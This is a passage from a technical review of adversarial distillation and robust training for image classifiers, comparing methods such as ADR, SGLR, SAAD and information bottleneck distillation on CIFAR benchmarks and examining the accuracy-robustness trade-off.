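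Class similarities alone are not enough either. Natural soft labels encode them, yet in Kuang and colleagues' experiments, students trained on these labels had 4.6 points less AutoAttack accuracy than students trained on hard labels. What makes a soft label useful must therefore depend on the teacher's adversarial training. It could be information about which classes an attack can confuse, or a better estimate of the right label for an attacked image. Shuffling the probabilities of the wrong classes within each robust label would help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the similarities without changing the label's entropy.

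### Networks that make their own soft labels

If the benefit required a superior teacher, a network could not provide it for itself. Wu and colleagues' method, annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR), has no separate teacher. It keeps a running average $\theta_t$ of the student's weights $\theta_s$ and updates it after every training step:

$$\theta_t \leftarrow \gamma\,\theta_t + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_s$$

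With $\gamma = 0.995$, the average changes slowly. Let $P_t(x)$ be the averaged network's probabilities for the clean image at temperature $\tau$, and let $y$ be the hard label. The new label is

$$P(x) = \lambda_x P_t(x) + (1-\lambda_x)\,y, \qquad \lambda_x = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\big(\lambda - (\max_c P_t(x)_c - P_t(x)_y)\big)$$

where $P_t(x)_y$ is the probability of the correct class and the clip keeps $\lambda_x$ between 0 and 1. This label replaces the hard one in both the attack and the training loss. On CIFAR-10, $\lambda$ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 during training while the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the label relies more on the averaged network as that network improves.

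The correction to $\lambda$ matters when the averaged network is wrong, because it ensures that the correct class always has the highest probability in the label. Suppose the network gives a cat photograph probabilities of 0.3 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.1 for truck, and $\lambda$ is 0.8. Without the correction, the label would be 0.44 cat and 0.48 dog. The correction lowers $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives 0.65 cat and 0.30 dog.

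Li and colleagues' method, self-guided label refinement (SGLR), averages the network's outputs instead of its weights. At step $t$ it mixes the probabilities $f_t$ for the clean image $x$ and the attacked image $x'$, adds the mixture to a running average, and combines that average with the hard label:

$$\tilde p_t = \alpha\,\tilde p_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\big[\lambda f_t(x) + (1-\lambda) f_t(x')\big], \qquad y_t = r\,\tilde p_t + (1-r)\,y$$

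The share $r$ has to stay small. At temperature 1, raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 reduced clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%.

Both papers tested their method with ResNet-18 against standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy is for the best checkpoint, and all figures are percentages:

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | CIFAR-100 clean | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
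|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels (Wu and colleagues) | 82.52 | 48.81 | 43.19 | 55.81 | 24.95 | 19.66 |
| ADR | 82.41 | 50.38 | 47.18 | 56.10 | 26.87 | 24.23 |
| Hard labels (Li and colleagues) | 80.7 | 47.7 | 40.2 | 53.9 | 22.7 | 18.1 |
| SGLR | 82.9 | 51.2 | 50.2 | 56.9 | 27.5 | 26.7 |

Neither method lowers clean accuracy much, and SGLR raises it by two to three points. On CIFAR-10, SGLR added 3.5 points of AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint and 10.0 at the last, which narrowed the gap between the two checkpoints from 7.5 points to 1.0. Label smoothing added only 0.7 points at the best checkpoint but narrowed the gap to 3.8. Softness could therefore account for more than half of SGLR's reduction in overfitting but only a fifth of its gain in peak robustness. These estimates are rough because Li and colleagues did not match the softness of the two kinds of label.

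ADR's gain is much larger than the variation between runs. Over five runs, Wu and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 54.91% under 100-step PGD, compared with 52.60% for hard labels, and both standard deviations were below 0.2 points. They also found no sign of gradient masking, since accuracy fell to zero as the perturbation limit grew and hardly changed after about 16 PGD steps.

Part of the benefit overlaps with that of weight averaging, which can improve robustness without changing the labels. On CIFAR-10, testing the averaged network instead of the student raised the AutoAttack accuracy of hard-label training from 48.81% to 49.93%. Adding ADR's labels raised it further to 50.85%. The labels therefore added 0.9 points with averaging, compared with 1.6 points without averaging.

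Wu and colleagues also compare ADR with distillation on CIFAR-100, listing 28.50% for ADR and 26.70% for RSLAD. But the 28.50% came from combining ADR with weight averaging and adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its weights. ADR alone reached 26.87%, about the same as RSLAD, which uses a separately trained teacher.

Huang, Chen and colleagues report similar evidence in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation* (2023). They used RSLAD to train a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different teachers. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher, the student reached 49.06% AutoAttack accuracy. With a much larger teacher, which itself scored 57.71%, the student reached 48.66%. Adversarial training without a teacher gave 47.69%.

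Robust soft labels can therefore help even when the teacher is no stronger than the student. The teacher may still need adversarial training, because the averaged networks in ADR and SGLR also learn from attacked images.

### Does self-guided refinement reduce information?

Li and colleagues explain SGLR with mutual information, but of a different kind from $I(X;Z)$. They consider how much the network's weights $w$ reveal about the labels. With $y'$ for the correct label of an attacked image, they write the expected cross-entropy as

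$$H(y'\,|\,x') + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y'\,|\,x')\,\|\,f(x',w)\big)\big] - I(w;y'\,|\,x')$$

The last term has a minus sign, so a network can lower its training loss by storing more label information in its weights, including information about wrong labels. Li and colleagues argue that soft labels limit this memorisation.

Their measurements do not establish this. They cannot compute the last term, so they approximate an upper bound on it under Gaussian assumptions. The bound covers all the information the weights contain about the training set, including the images. It rises as robust overfitting begins, but information about the images could cause the rise. They plot the bound only for training with hard labels, so the plot cannot show that SGLR lowers it.

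Their theorem covers a label mixed with a uniform distribution, which is label smoothing. It is correct because the uniform part does not depend on the weights, so it dilutes the information about them. If the original label makes up 80% of the mixture, at most 80% of the information remains. SGLR instead mixes in the network's own output, which depends on the weights and may add information about them. The theorem therefore supports label smoothing, which did worse in Li and colleagues' experiments, but does not extend to SGLR, which did better.

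More direct evidence comes from training on CIFAR-10 with random labels assigned to 40% of the images. When trained on hard labels, the network eventually fitted nearly all of them, including the wrong ones. With SGLR, its training accuracy stayed below the share of images with untouched labels. SGLR therefore reduces memorisation of wrong labels, regardless of its effect on the mutual information.

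### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues observed that a more robust teacher helps only up to a point, after which students get worse. They called this robust saturation, and the usual explanation is that a small student cannot imitate a much larger network. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tested this explanation by using RSLAD to train ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 with teachers from RobustBench. The teachers are wide residual networks (WRN), whose names give the number of layers and then the width:

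| Teacher | Teacher's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's AutoAttack accuracy | Student's late loss under PGD-20 | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 points | 98.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 points | 67.7% |
| WRN-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 points | 19.9% |
| WRN-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 points | 14.9% |

Teacher size cannot be the main cause, because the smallest teacher produced the weakest student. The two weakest students scored below the 46.46% that Lee and Chung report for TRADES, which uses no teacher. Both students overfitted badly, as the fourth column shows.

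Lee and Chung attribute the failures to teachers that remain very confident on images attacked to fool the student. These low-entropy outputs are close to hard labels, so the student loses the protection against overfitting that soft labels provide. To measure the effect, they train students on different samples of the data and compute the adversarial variance, which is the average KL divergence between the students' combined prediction for an attacked image and each student's own prediction. The variance was 0.006 with the WRN-34-10 teacher and 0.306 with the WRN-28-10 teacher.

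They also mixed the true hard label into the WRN-70-16 teacher's outputs. The student's adversarial variance rose steadily as the hard label's share increased, and higher variance went with more overfitting. This experiment gives stronger evidence than a comparison between teachers, which differ in many ways. It does not separate the effect of softness from that of class similarities, because mixing in the hard label reduces both.

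The last column of the table measures whether an attack on the student also affects the teacher. With $\delta_S$ for the perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ for the one that attacks the teacher, an image is transferable if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,T(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

An image is transferable if the student's attack moves the teacher's output closer to what the teacher outputs when attacked directly than to what it outputs on the clean image. Lee and Chung call the shortage of such images the central cause of failure, but one of their tests casts doubt on this. Training on only the 4,839 transferable images gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 44.00%, compared with 44.42% for all 50,000. Removing the supposedly harmful images did not help, though Lee and Chung attribute this to the smaller training set.

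### Partial trust and a moving target

Several methods try to correct the teacher's influence. One of them, introspective adversarial distillation (IAD), by Jianing Zhu and colleagues, addresses wrong predictions by the teacher. As the student improves during training, attacks on it increasingly fool the teacher too. IAD estimates how reliable the teacher is on each attacked image, and where reliability is low, it gives less weight to the teacher's predictions and more to the student's own.

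Adaptive adversarial distillation (AdaAD), the method of Huang and colleagues, addresses a different problem. ARD and RSLAD use the teacher's output on the clean image as the target for every perturbed version of it. Huang and colleagues argue that this makes the student's output too uniform around each image and costs clean accuracy. AdaAD queries the teacher at the perturbed image instead:

$$\min_S \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)$$

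Like Zi and colleagues, they print the student's distribution first. The attack searches for the point where the student's and teacher's distributions differ most, and training reduces the difference there. If the teacher's probability for cat falls from 0.70 on the clean photograph to 0.55 at that point, the student's target falls too. Each attack step takes more computation than in RSLAD because it needs gradients from both networks.

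Huang and colleagues report that, with a WRN-34-20 teacher on CIFAR-10, AdaAD reached 85.58% clean and 51.37% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 83.52% and 48.66% for RSLAD and 84.71% and 49.85% for IAD. Combining AdaAD with IAD gave 85.04% clean accuracy and the highest AutoAttack accuracy, 52.96%, perhaps because AdaAD alone also trains the student to copy the teacher's mistakes on perturbed images. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD's clean accuracy was 2.6 points higher than RSLAD's, but its AutoAttack accuracy was 1.0 point lower.

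The moving target also allows a larger perturbation limit during training. With a training limit of 32/255, AdaAD's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 54.23%, still measured at 8/255, and its clean accuracy barely changed. The other methods fell below 40% under the same attack. With fixed labels, the student has to give nearly the same answer even for images the attack has changed a lot.

### Weighting images by the teacher's entropy

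Lee and Chung's own method, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), gives less weight to images on which the teacher is overconfident. Each image's distillation loss $L_i$ is multiplied by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

$$L_{\mathrm{SAAD}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\big(T(x_i+\delta_{S,i})\big)\,L_i$$

In the earlier cat example, the robust label had an entropy of 0.746 nats and the natural one 0.109, so an image with a teacher output like the first would count almost seven times as much. For $L_i$, Lee and Chung use the loss of IGDM, an earlier method that also transfers information about the teacher's gradients. They compared the methods with a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10:

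| Method | WRN-34-20 teacher, clean | AutoAttack | WRN-94-16 teacher, clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 85.57% | 48.78% | 84.63% | 41.66% |
| RSLAD | 84.12% | 50.58% | 84.28% | 44.42% |
| IAD | 84.64% | 48.67% | 84.43% | 41.80% |
| AdaAD | 85.10% | 52.43% | 85.07% | 44.55% |
| IGDM | 85.31% | 52.55% | 84.75% | 44.94% |
| SAAD | 85.78% | 52.69% | 84.27% | 50.34% |

IAD outperformed RSLAD in Huang and colleagues' experiments, but it has no advantage here with the same WRN-34-20 teacher. IAD also does poorly with the WRN-94-16 teacher, probably because that teacher is usually right, so a test of its reliability does not detect that its labels are too hard. AdaAD helps with the less robust teacher but does not prevent saturation.

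SAAD added 5.4 points to IGDM with the WRN-94-16 teacher and almost nothing with the WRN-34-20 teacher, whose labels are already soft. On CIFAR-100, with another highly robust teacher, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.81% to 27.58% and clean accuracy from 56.36% to 59.11%. A variant adds distillation on clean images where the teacher is confident. With the WRN-28-10 teacher on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 83.69% to 86.39% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 50.35% to 49.72%.

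Early stopping might provide much of SAAD's gain. Lee and Chung report 40.85% for standard adversarial training, close to the last-checkpoint results in other papers, which suggests that Lee and Chung also measured accuracy at the end of training. With the WRN-94-16 teacher, SAAD reduced the drop in PGD-20 accuracy late in training from 5.44 points to 0.93. The entropy weights also shrink the overall training signal, which could limit overfitting by itself. Shuffling the weights among the images would test whether it matters which image gets which weight.

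SAAD also does not remove saturation. The WRN-94-16 teacher is far more robust than the WRN-34-20 teacher, but its student is still 2.35 points less robust.

### Uneven robustness between classes

Average robust accuracy can hide classes that remain easy to attack. In *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that the softness of each class's labels affects how robustness is distributed across classes. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the same label smoothing for every class, moving 0.2 of the probability to the wrong classes. They then moved only 0.05 for hard classes and 0.35 for easy ones. Under PGD, accuracy on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% to 30.2% and from 30.9% to 39.1%, while the average barely changed, from 52.12% to 52.36%.

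Their method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), applies this to a teacher's labels by giving each class its own temperature. To equalize error across classes, ABSLD lowers the temperature of any class on which the student's error is above average, which sharpens that class's labels and strengthens the training signal. Zhao and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with one hard and one easy class, that sharper labels for the hard class narrow the error gap, provided the hard class still has the larger error afterwards.

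This result complicates the label-noise explanation. If hard classes are hard because their attacked images are more ambiguous, the correct labels for those images should be softer, yet sharper labels made these classes more robust. Sharper labels may simply make the network favour the hard classes over the easy ones, which would also explain why the average hardly moved.

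## Information bottleneck distillation: both routes in one loss

Robust soft labels act on a student only through its outputs. Information bottleneck distillation (IBD), which Kuang and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses the teacher to guide the student's internal layers. They derive the whole loss from the information bottleneck, so IBD combines an information objective with robust soft labels. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, IBD reached 52.11% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 51.52% for RSLAD and 49.92% for InfoAT, the best of the earlier bottleneck methods in their comparison.

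### From class centres to teacher features

Kuang and colleagues start from CEB, which pulls each image's representation towards a learned centre for its class. They object that a class label says too little about a high-dimensional representation, since every photograph of a cat gets the same centre. IBD gives each photograph its own centre, which consists of the features that an adversarially trained teacher computes from it. Writing $T$ for these intermediate features, the objective and its bound are

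$$I(Z;Y) - \beta\,I(X;Z\,|\,T) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln q(y\,|\,z) - \beta \ln\frac{p(z\,|\,x)}{q(z\,|\,t)}\Big]$$

The term with $q(y\,|\,z)$ is the usual negative cross-entropy of a classifier. Kuang and colleagues replace the true label in it with the teacher's soft label for the clean image, $y_t$. The bound then applies to labels drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, including the teacher's mistakes, rather than to the true labels.

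The other part compares two distributions for the student's representation. One is centred on the student's own features, $f_s(x)$, and the other on the teacher's, $f_t(x)$. Kuang and colleagues make both Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every dimension. Two such distributions have the same shape and differ only in their means, so the KL divergence reduces to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z\,|\,x)\,\|\,q(z\,|\,t)\big) = \tfrac12\,\|f_s(x) - f_t(x)\|^2$$

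A feature that is 3 in the student and 1 in the teacher contributes 2 nats. The factor of one half only rescales $\beta$. The compression term of the bottleneck is therefore a feature-matching loss, which pulls the student's intermediate features towards the teacher's.

### Pairing the layers

The student and the teacher may have different numbers of layers, so the method needs a rule for which layers to compare. Kuang and colleagues adapt an attention mechanism from ordinary distillation, where methods such as AFD and SemCKD learn how strongly to connect each pair of layers, as *Categories of Response-Based, Feature-Based, and Relation-Based Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes. It works in three steps:

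1. Average each channel of a layer over all positions in the image, then pass the result through a small learned transformation. This gives a query vector for each teacher layer and a key vector for each student layer.
2. Score every query against every key, and apply a softmax to turn the scores into weights. For each teacher layer $i$, the weights $a_{ij}$ over the student's layers $j$ add up to 1.
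3. Resize the feature maps to a common size, average them over their channels, and multiply the squared distance between each pair of averaged maps by its weight.

Because the last step averages over channels, a small feature loss does not guarantee a small value of the quantity that the derivation bounds. Suppose that at some position the teacher's two channels have the values 1 and 3 and the student's have 3 and 1. Both average to 2, so the loss is zero, although the KL divergence between the full features is 4 nats.

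Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, so it can also favour pairs of layers that are already similar. If one student layer is at a distance of 0.2 from a teacher layer and another is at 1.0, equal weights give a loss of 0.6. Moving all the weight to the closer layer reduces the loss to 0.2 without changing either network's features.

### The complete loss

For adversarial training, Kuang and colleagues attack each image $x$ with the method from TRADES, which pushes the student's output on the attacked image $x'$ away from its output on the clean one. With $S$ for the student's output probabilities and $\bar t_i$ and $\bar s_j$ for the averaged feature maps, the loss is

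$$\begin{aligned} &(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y_t, S(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y_t, S(x')\big) \\ &\quad + \beta \sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,\big\|\bar t_i(x') - \bar s_j(x')\big\|^2 \end{aligned}$$

They set $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the values that gave the best robustness in their tests, so attacked images get nine tenths of the weight in the label loss. The soft label comes from the clean image, but the teacher's and student's features both come from the attacked one, so the student learns to match the teacher's internal response to an attack.

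Without its feature term, the IBD loss is nearly the same as RSLAD's. Both train the student to match the teacher's label for the clean image on clean and attacked inputs. RSLAD uses KL divergence and IBD uses cross-entropy, but Melis and colleagues showed that the two have the same gradient when the label is fixed. The methods still differ in the attack, which in RSLAD pushes the student's output away from the teacher's label, and in training settings such as the number of epochs (200 for IBD and 300 in Zi and colleagues' own RSLAD experiments).

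### Does the feature term compress anything?

The following argument is not in Kuang and colleagues' paper. It concerns a quantity in their objective, $I(X;Z\,|\,T)$, which is the information about the image $X$ that the student's representation $Z$ adds to the teacher's features $T$.

Almost any network gives different photographs different features. The teacher's features then identify the photograph, so the student's representation cannot add anything:

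$$I(X;Z\,|\,T) \le H(X\,|\,T) = 0$$

This is true for every student, even an untrained one. The feature loss is a positive upper bound on a quantity that is already zero, so lowering the bound does not change the quantity.

The problem remains if the teacher discards some information, so that $I(X;Z\,|\,T)$ can be positive. Kuang and colleagues' own derivation uses the identity

$$I(X;Z\,|\,T) = I(X;Z) - I(T;Z)$$

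Training can lower the left-hand side by reducing $I(X;Z)$ (compression) or raising $I(T;Z)$ (imitation). A student that copies the teacher exactly brings the difference to zero while $I(X;Z)$ stays as large as the teacher's, so the loss does not require the student to compress the image.

CEB has a safeguard that IBD lacks, a tight limit on how much information $Z$ can contain about the image $X$. Fischer aims for the point at which $I(X;Z)$, $I(Z;Y)$ and $I(X;Y)$ are equal, which he calls the minimum necessary information. CEB conditions on the label, so when $I(X;Z\,|\,Y)$ is zero, $I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y)$, which cannot exceed the 2.303 nats of a CIFAR-10 label. Because IBD conditions on the teacher's features instead, its limit is the information those features contain about the image, which may be thousands of nats.

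The loss can even be lower for the less compressed representation. Suppose there are four equally likely photographs, two of cats and two of dogs. The teacher has a single feature, with the values 1 and 2 for the cats and 3 and 4 for the dogs. One student copies these values, while another outputs 1.5 for both cats and 3.5 for both dogs. Without noise, the copy has 1.386 nats of information about the image and the other student has 0.693, all of it about the label. The second student scores better on the information bottleneck objective, but the copy scores better on feature matching because its squared distance from the teacher is 0 on every photograph, compared with 0.25 for the second student.

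The same squared distance appears in an earlier method with the opposite interpretation. Ahn, Damianou and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Information Distillation for Knowledge Transfer*, set out to maximise the mutual information between the teacher's layers and the student's. They use the bound

$$I(T;Z) \;\ge\; H(T) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(t\,|\,z)\big]$$

If $q$ is a unit-variance Gaussian centered on the student's feature, the last term is minus half the squared distance, plus a constant. Reducing the distance therefore raises a lower bound on $I(T;Z)$. *Quantifying Knowledge Distillation Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) describes the method in the same way. Both networks compute their features from the same image, so $I(X;Z)$ is at least as large as $I(T;Z)$. Matching full feature vectors thus puts a lower bound on the information the student retains about the image,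 whereas a bottleneck needs an upper bound.

Ahn and colleagues also warn against fixing the variance at 1. A teacher's layer may contain activations irrelevant to the student's task, and matching every activation wastes the student's capacity. Their method learns a separate variance for each channel, which lets training ignore the channels that are hard to predict. IBD has no such variances, although its channel averaging and attention weights could have a similar effect.

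A weaker version of Kuang and colleagues' claim might be true. If adversarial training has led the teacher to discard fragile details, a student that copies the teacher's features may discard them too. But the compression would then come from the teacher's training, and the feature term would only pass it on to the student. Kuang and colleagues do not estimate any mutual information, including $I(X;Z)$ for the teacher or the student, so their experiments cannot show whether either network compresses its input.

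### What the feature term adds

The ablations separate the feature term from the soft labels fairly well. Kuang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10 with no feature matching, with matching between corresponding layers, and with the attention weights. The teacher was either another ResNet-18 or a WideResNet-34-10 that scored 53.08% under AutoAttack. The students' AutoAttack accuracies were:

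| Teacher | No feature matching | Corresponding layers | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.63% | 51.12% | 51.46% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 51.48% | 51.61% | 52.11% |

With the larger teacher, the student without feature matching scored 51.48%, nearly the same as RSLAD's 51.52%, which is expected given how similar the two losses are. The feature term adds 0.63 points, mostly from the attention weights.

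Standard adversarial training scored 47.73% in the same paper, so IBD's total gain is 4.38 points, of which the feature term accounts for about a seventh. When Kuang and colleagues kept feature matching but used hard labels, the student scored 48.35%, below the 49.58% of TRADES.

A gain of 0.63 points corresponds to 63 of the 10,000 test images, and Kuang and colleagues give no standard deviations. The variation could be larger than this gain, because they report 51.46% for the ResNet-18 student with a ResNet-18 teacher in the ablation above, but 50.52% for the same architectures in a comparison of teachers. They don't explain the difference, which might come from a different teacher or random seed. If the lower figure is right, feature matching did not help this pair, since the student scored 50.63% without it.

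A more robust teacher does little to help a small student. Three wide residual teachers had AutoAttack accuracies ranging from 53.08% to 64.25%, but their ResNet-18 students all scored between 51.6% and 52.2%, and the weakest teacher produced the best student. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to robust saturation. A WideResNet-34-10 student benefited more from a stronger teacher, scoring 55.65% with the weakest of the three and 57.12% with the strongest.

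The student that reaches 55.65% has the same architecture as its teacher and beats it by 2.6 points. It also beats LTD, another distillation method, which reaches 54.45% at the same network size. When both methods add adversarial weight perturbation, IBD reaches 57.18% and LTD 56.94%, so the lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.24. Without an ablation at this size, it is unclear how much of either lead comes from the features.

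On CIFAR-100, IBD's lead over RSLAD looks much larger, at 29.21% to 26.73%, but the two students may have had different teachers. Kuang and colleagues list a WideResNet-34-10 as their teacher. The RSLAD accuracies they report, both clean and robust, are all within 0.1 points of those that Zi and colleagues had published using a WideResNet-70-16 teacher. If Kuang and colleagues also used that teacher for RSLAD, part of the 2.5-point lead could come from the choice of teacher.

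### The 2026 reproduction

Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues (2026) reproduced IBD as a baseline for their own methods in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation*. They used the same architectures and the same values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and obtained 51.81% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, only 0.3 points below the original result.

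In one setup, they applied weight decay, a penalty on large weights, to every trained parameter. After about a dozen epochs, each teacher layer's attention was spread equally across all the student's layers. Weight decay probably explains this, because it shrinks the parameters that compute the attention scores towards zero, which makes the scores equal. Kuang and colleagues report the same strength of weight decay but show attention matrices with a clear structure, so the two implementations may differ.

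In the other setup, Takahashi and colleagues exempted the attention module from weight decay and used 20 PGD steps in training instead of 10. The attention weights then became highly concentrated, with some close to 1, as one would expect if training took the shortcut of favouring layers that are already similar. They did not test that explanation.

None of this had much effect on the student:

| Version of IBD | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
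|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal weights | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| Concentrated weights | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| No attention module | 83.25% | 51.93% |

Removing the attention module increased robust accuracy by 0.12 points, whereas in Kuang and colleagues' ablation the attention weights provided most of the feature term's gain. The increase is too small to show that attention is harmful, but it does not support the claim that selecting the right layers matters.

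IBD's lead over RSLAD also shrank. Takahashi and colleagues report 51.78% for IBD and 51.49% for RSLAD on CIFAR-10, and 29.04% and 28.39% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 lead of 0.65 points is about a quarter of the original, mainly because RSLAD scored higher while IBD's score hardly changed. This fits the suspicion that the original baseline had a less suitable teacher.

Lowering $\alpha$ slightly, from 0.9 to 0.85, raised IBD's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.78% to 52.07%, a gain as large as its lead over RSLAD. The size of the student had a much larger effect. Accuracy rose from 48.82% with about 5 million parameters to 51.78% with 11 million (the ResNet-18) and 53.52% with 21 million.

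### Robustness without adversarial training of the student

Kuang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 with IBD on clean images only. It scored 25.49% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while CEB and HBaR without adversarial training scored 0%. The result looks like evidence that a better information bottleneck can be a strong defence by itself, although Korshunova and colleagues had concluded that bottlenecks alone are not.

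The comparison between the three bottlenecks is uneven. CEB and HBaR trained without attacked images, while IBD's student learned from the labels and features of a teacher that had gone through full adversarial training. The student reached about half of its teacher's 53.08% robust accuracy, so the result may show only how much robustness transfers from teacher to student.

Distillation without a bottleneck can transfer a similar amount of robustness. The MobileNetV2 that Goldblum and colleagues trained on clean images had 21.69% accuracy under PGD-20. Its teacher was probably the same network that Kuang and colleagues used, since both teachers were trained with TRADES and had a clean accuracy of 84.92%.

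The robustness a student gains from soft labels alone depends heavily on the teacher. When Goldblum and colleagues used a WideResNet-34-10 from standard adversarial training, the MobileNetV2 student scored 5.46% on CIFAR-10. A similar experiment on CIFAR-100 gave 1.30%. PGD-20 is also weaker than AutoAttack, under which Melis and colleagues' clean-image student kept only 0.52%. IBD's 25.49% may therefore be better than soft labels alone would achieve, possibly because IBD also matches the teacher's features.

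Two further runs would help to settle this. One would remove the feature term and keep the robust labels, to show what the features add. The other would keep the whole loss but use a normally trained teacher. The derivation of the bound doesn't assume a robust teacher, so the information argument applies equally to both teachers. If the student of the normal teacher had no robustness, as Goldblum and colleagues found with their students, the bottleneck could not be the source of the robustness.

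### Gradient masking and checkpoint selection

To check for gradient masking in the adversarially trained student, Kuang and colleagues ran several black-box attacks on CIFAR-10. For the transfer test they crafted PGD examples with 100 steps on a separate, adversarially trained network. SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs at randomly chosen points. The accuracies under white-box and black-box attacks were:

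| Attack | Standard adversarial training | RSLAD | IBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, white-box | 50.85% | 54.27% | 55.13% |
| AutoAttack | 47.73% | 51.52% | 52.11% |
| Transferred PGD | 59.83% | 62.13% | 63.98% |
| SPSA | 66.35% | 68.78% | 69.63% |
| Square Attack | 54.16% | 56.97% | 58.34% |

Every black-box attack succeeded less often than white-box PGD, as expected when the gradients are reliable. SPSA is the least informative of the three because it ran for only ten iterations and was weak against every model. IBD's accuracy also remained stable when Kuang and colleagues increased the number of PGD steps to 500.

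IBD's lead over standard adversarial training also holds under AutoAttack (4.4 points, against 4.3 under PGD), so the gain appears to be real, whatever causes it. These tests do not cover the student trained only on clean images, so its 25.49% needs a separate check.

Kuang and colleagues chose their best checkpoints using the test set, but this had little effect on IBD's results. IBD's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 52.11% at the best checkpoint to 52.05% at the last, while RSLAD's fell from 51.52% to 51.36%. IBD's lead over RSLAD is slightly larger at the last checkpoint, so the choice of checkpoint cannot explain it.

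The choice of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ is harder to rule out as an explanation for IBD's lead. Kuang and colleagues compared models trained at several values of each and kept the best, apparently using the same test images as for the reported results. Picking the best of several runs can raise a result by a few tenths of a point by chance, and IBD leads RSLAD on CIFAR-10 by only 0.59 points.

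## What the gains cost in clean accuracy, and attempts to lower the cost

Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' larger network from 95.2% to 87.3%. Most later methods start from this lower level, so a method said to lose no clean accuracy usually loses no more than adversarial training does. Researchers disagree about whether a robust network has to lose those roughly eight points, largely because their theories make different assumptions about the data.

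### A trade-off that more data cannot remove

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. Korshunova and colleagues later used it to test VIB. The distribution has one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. The label is 1 or −1, and the strong feature equals the label with probability $p$, here 95%. Each weak feature is a Gaussian with a variance of 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label. If $\eta$ is 0.3, a single weak feature has the right sign only 62% of the time, but the average of all hundred does 99.9% of the time.

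An attacker who may change each feature by $2\eta$, here 0.6, can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3 times the label. Their average then has the right sign 0.1% of the time. The strong feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.6 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages. On clean data, the strong feature points to a different label from the weak ones in 5% of cases, and the weak ones are right. Under the attack, the two conflict in 95% of cases, and the strong feature is right. Suppose a classifier is always right when they agree and follows the strong feature in a share $s$ of the conflicts. Its clean error is $0.05s$ and its robust accuracy is $0.95s$. Making mistakes when the features agree does not improve this ratio, so for any classifier and any $p$ of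 at least one half,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p} \times \text{clean error}$$

With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 99.9% has at most 1.9%. Unlimited training data would not raise these limits, because they apply even to the best possible classifier.

The result assumes that the only feature that survives the attack is sometimes wrong, since at $p = 1$ a classifier could use it alone and have perfect clean and robust accuracy. It also assumes that the attack is strong enough to make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. Neither assumption obviously holds for photographs at a limit of 8/255, where a person can usually still recognise the object.

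### What the decomposition of robust error proves

TRADES is based on splitting robust error into natural error and boundary error. The large TRADES network that several papers use as a teacher has a clean accuracy of 84.92% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 53.08%. Its robust error of 46.92% is the sum of 15.08% natural error and 31.84% boundary error. The split is an identity that holds for every classifier and allows both parts to be zero, so it does not imply that reducing one part must increase the other.

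Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a separate example. Points lie on a line divided into stripes, each as wide as the perturbation limit, and neighbouring stripes belong to different classes. The most accurate classifier follows the stripes and has no natural error, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each. This proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but only for data in which every point lies within the attacker's reach of the other class.

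### Separated classes and limited data

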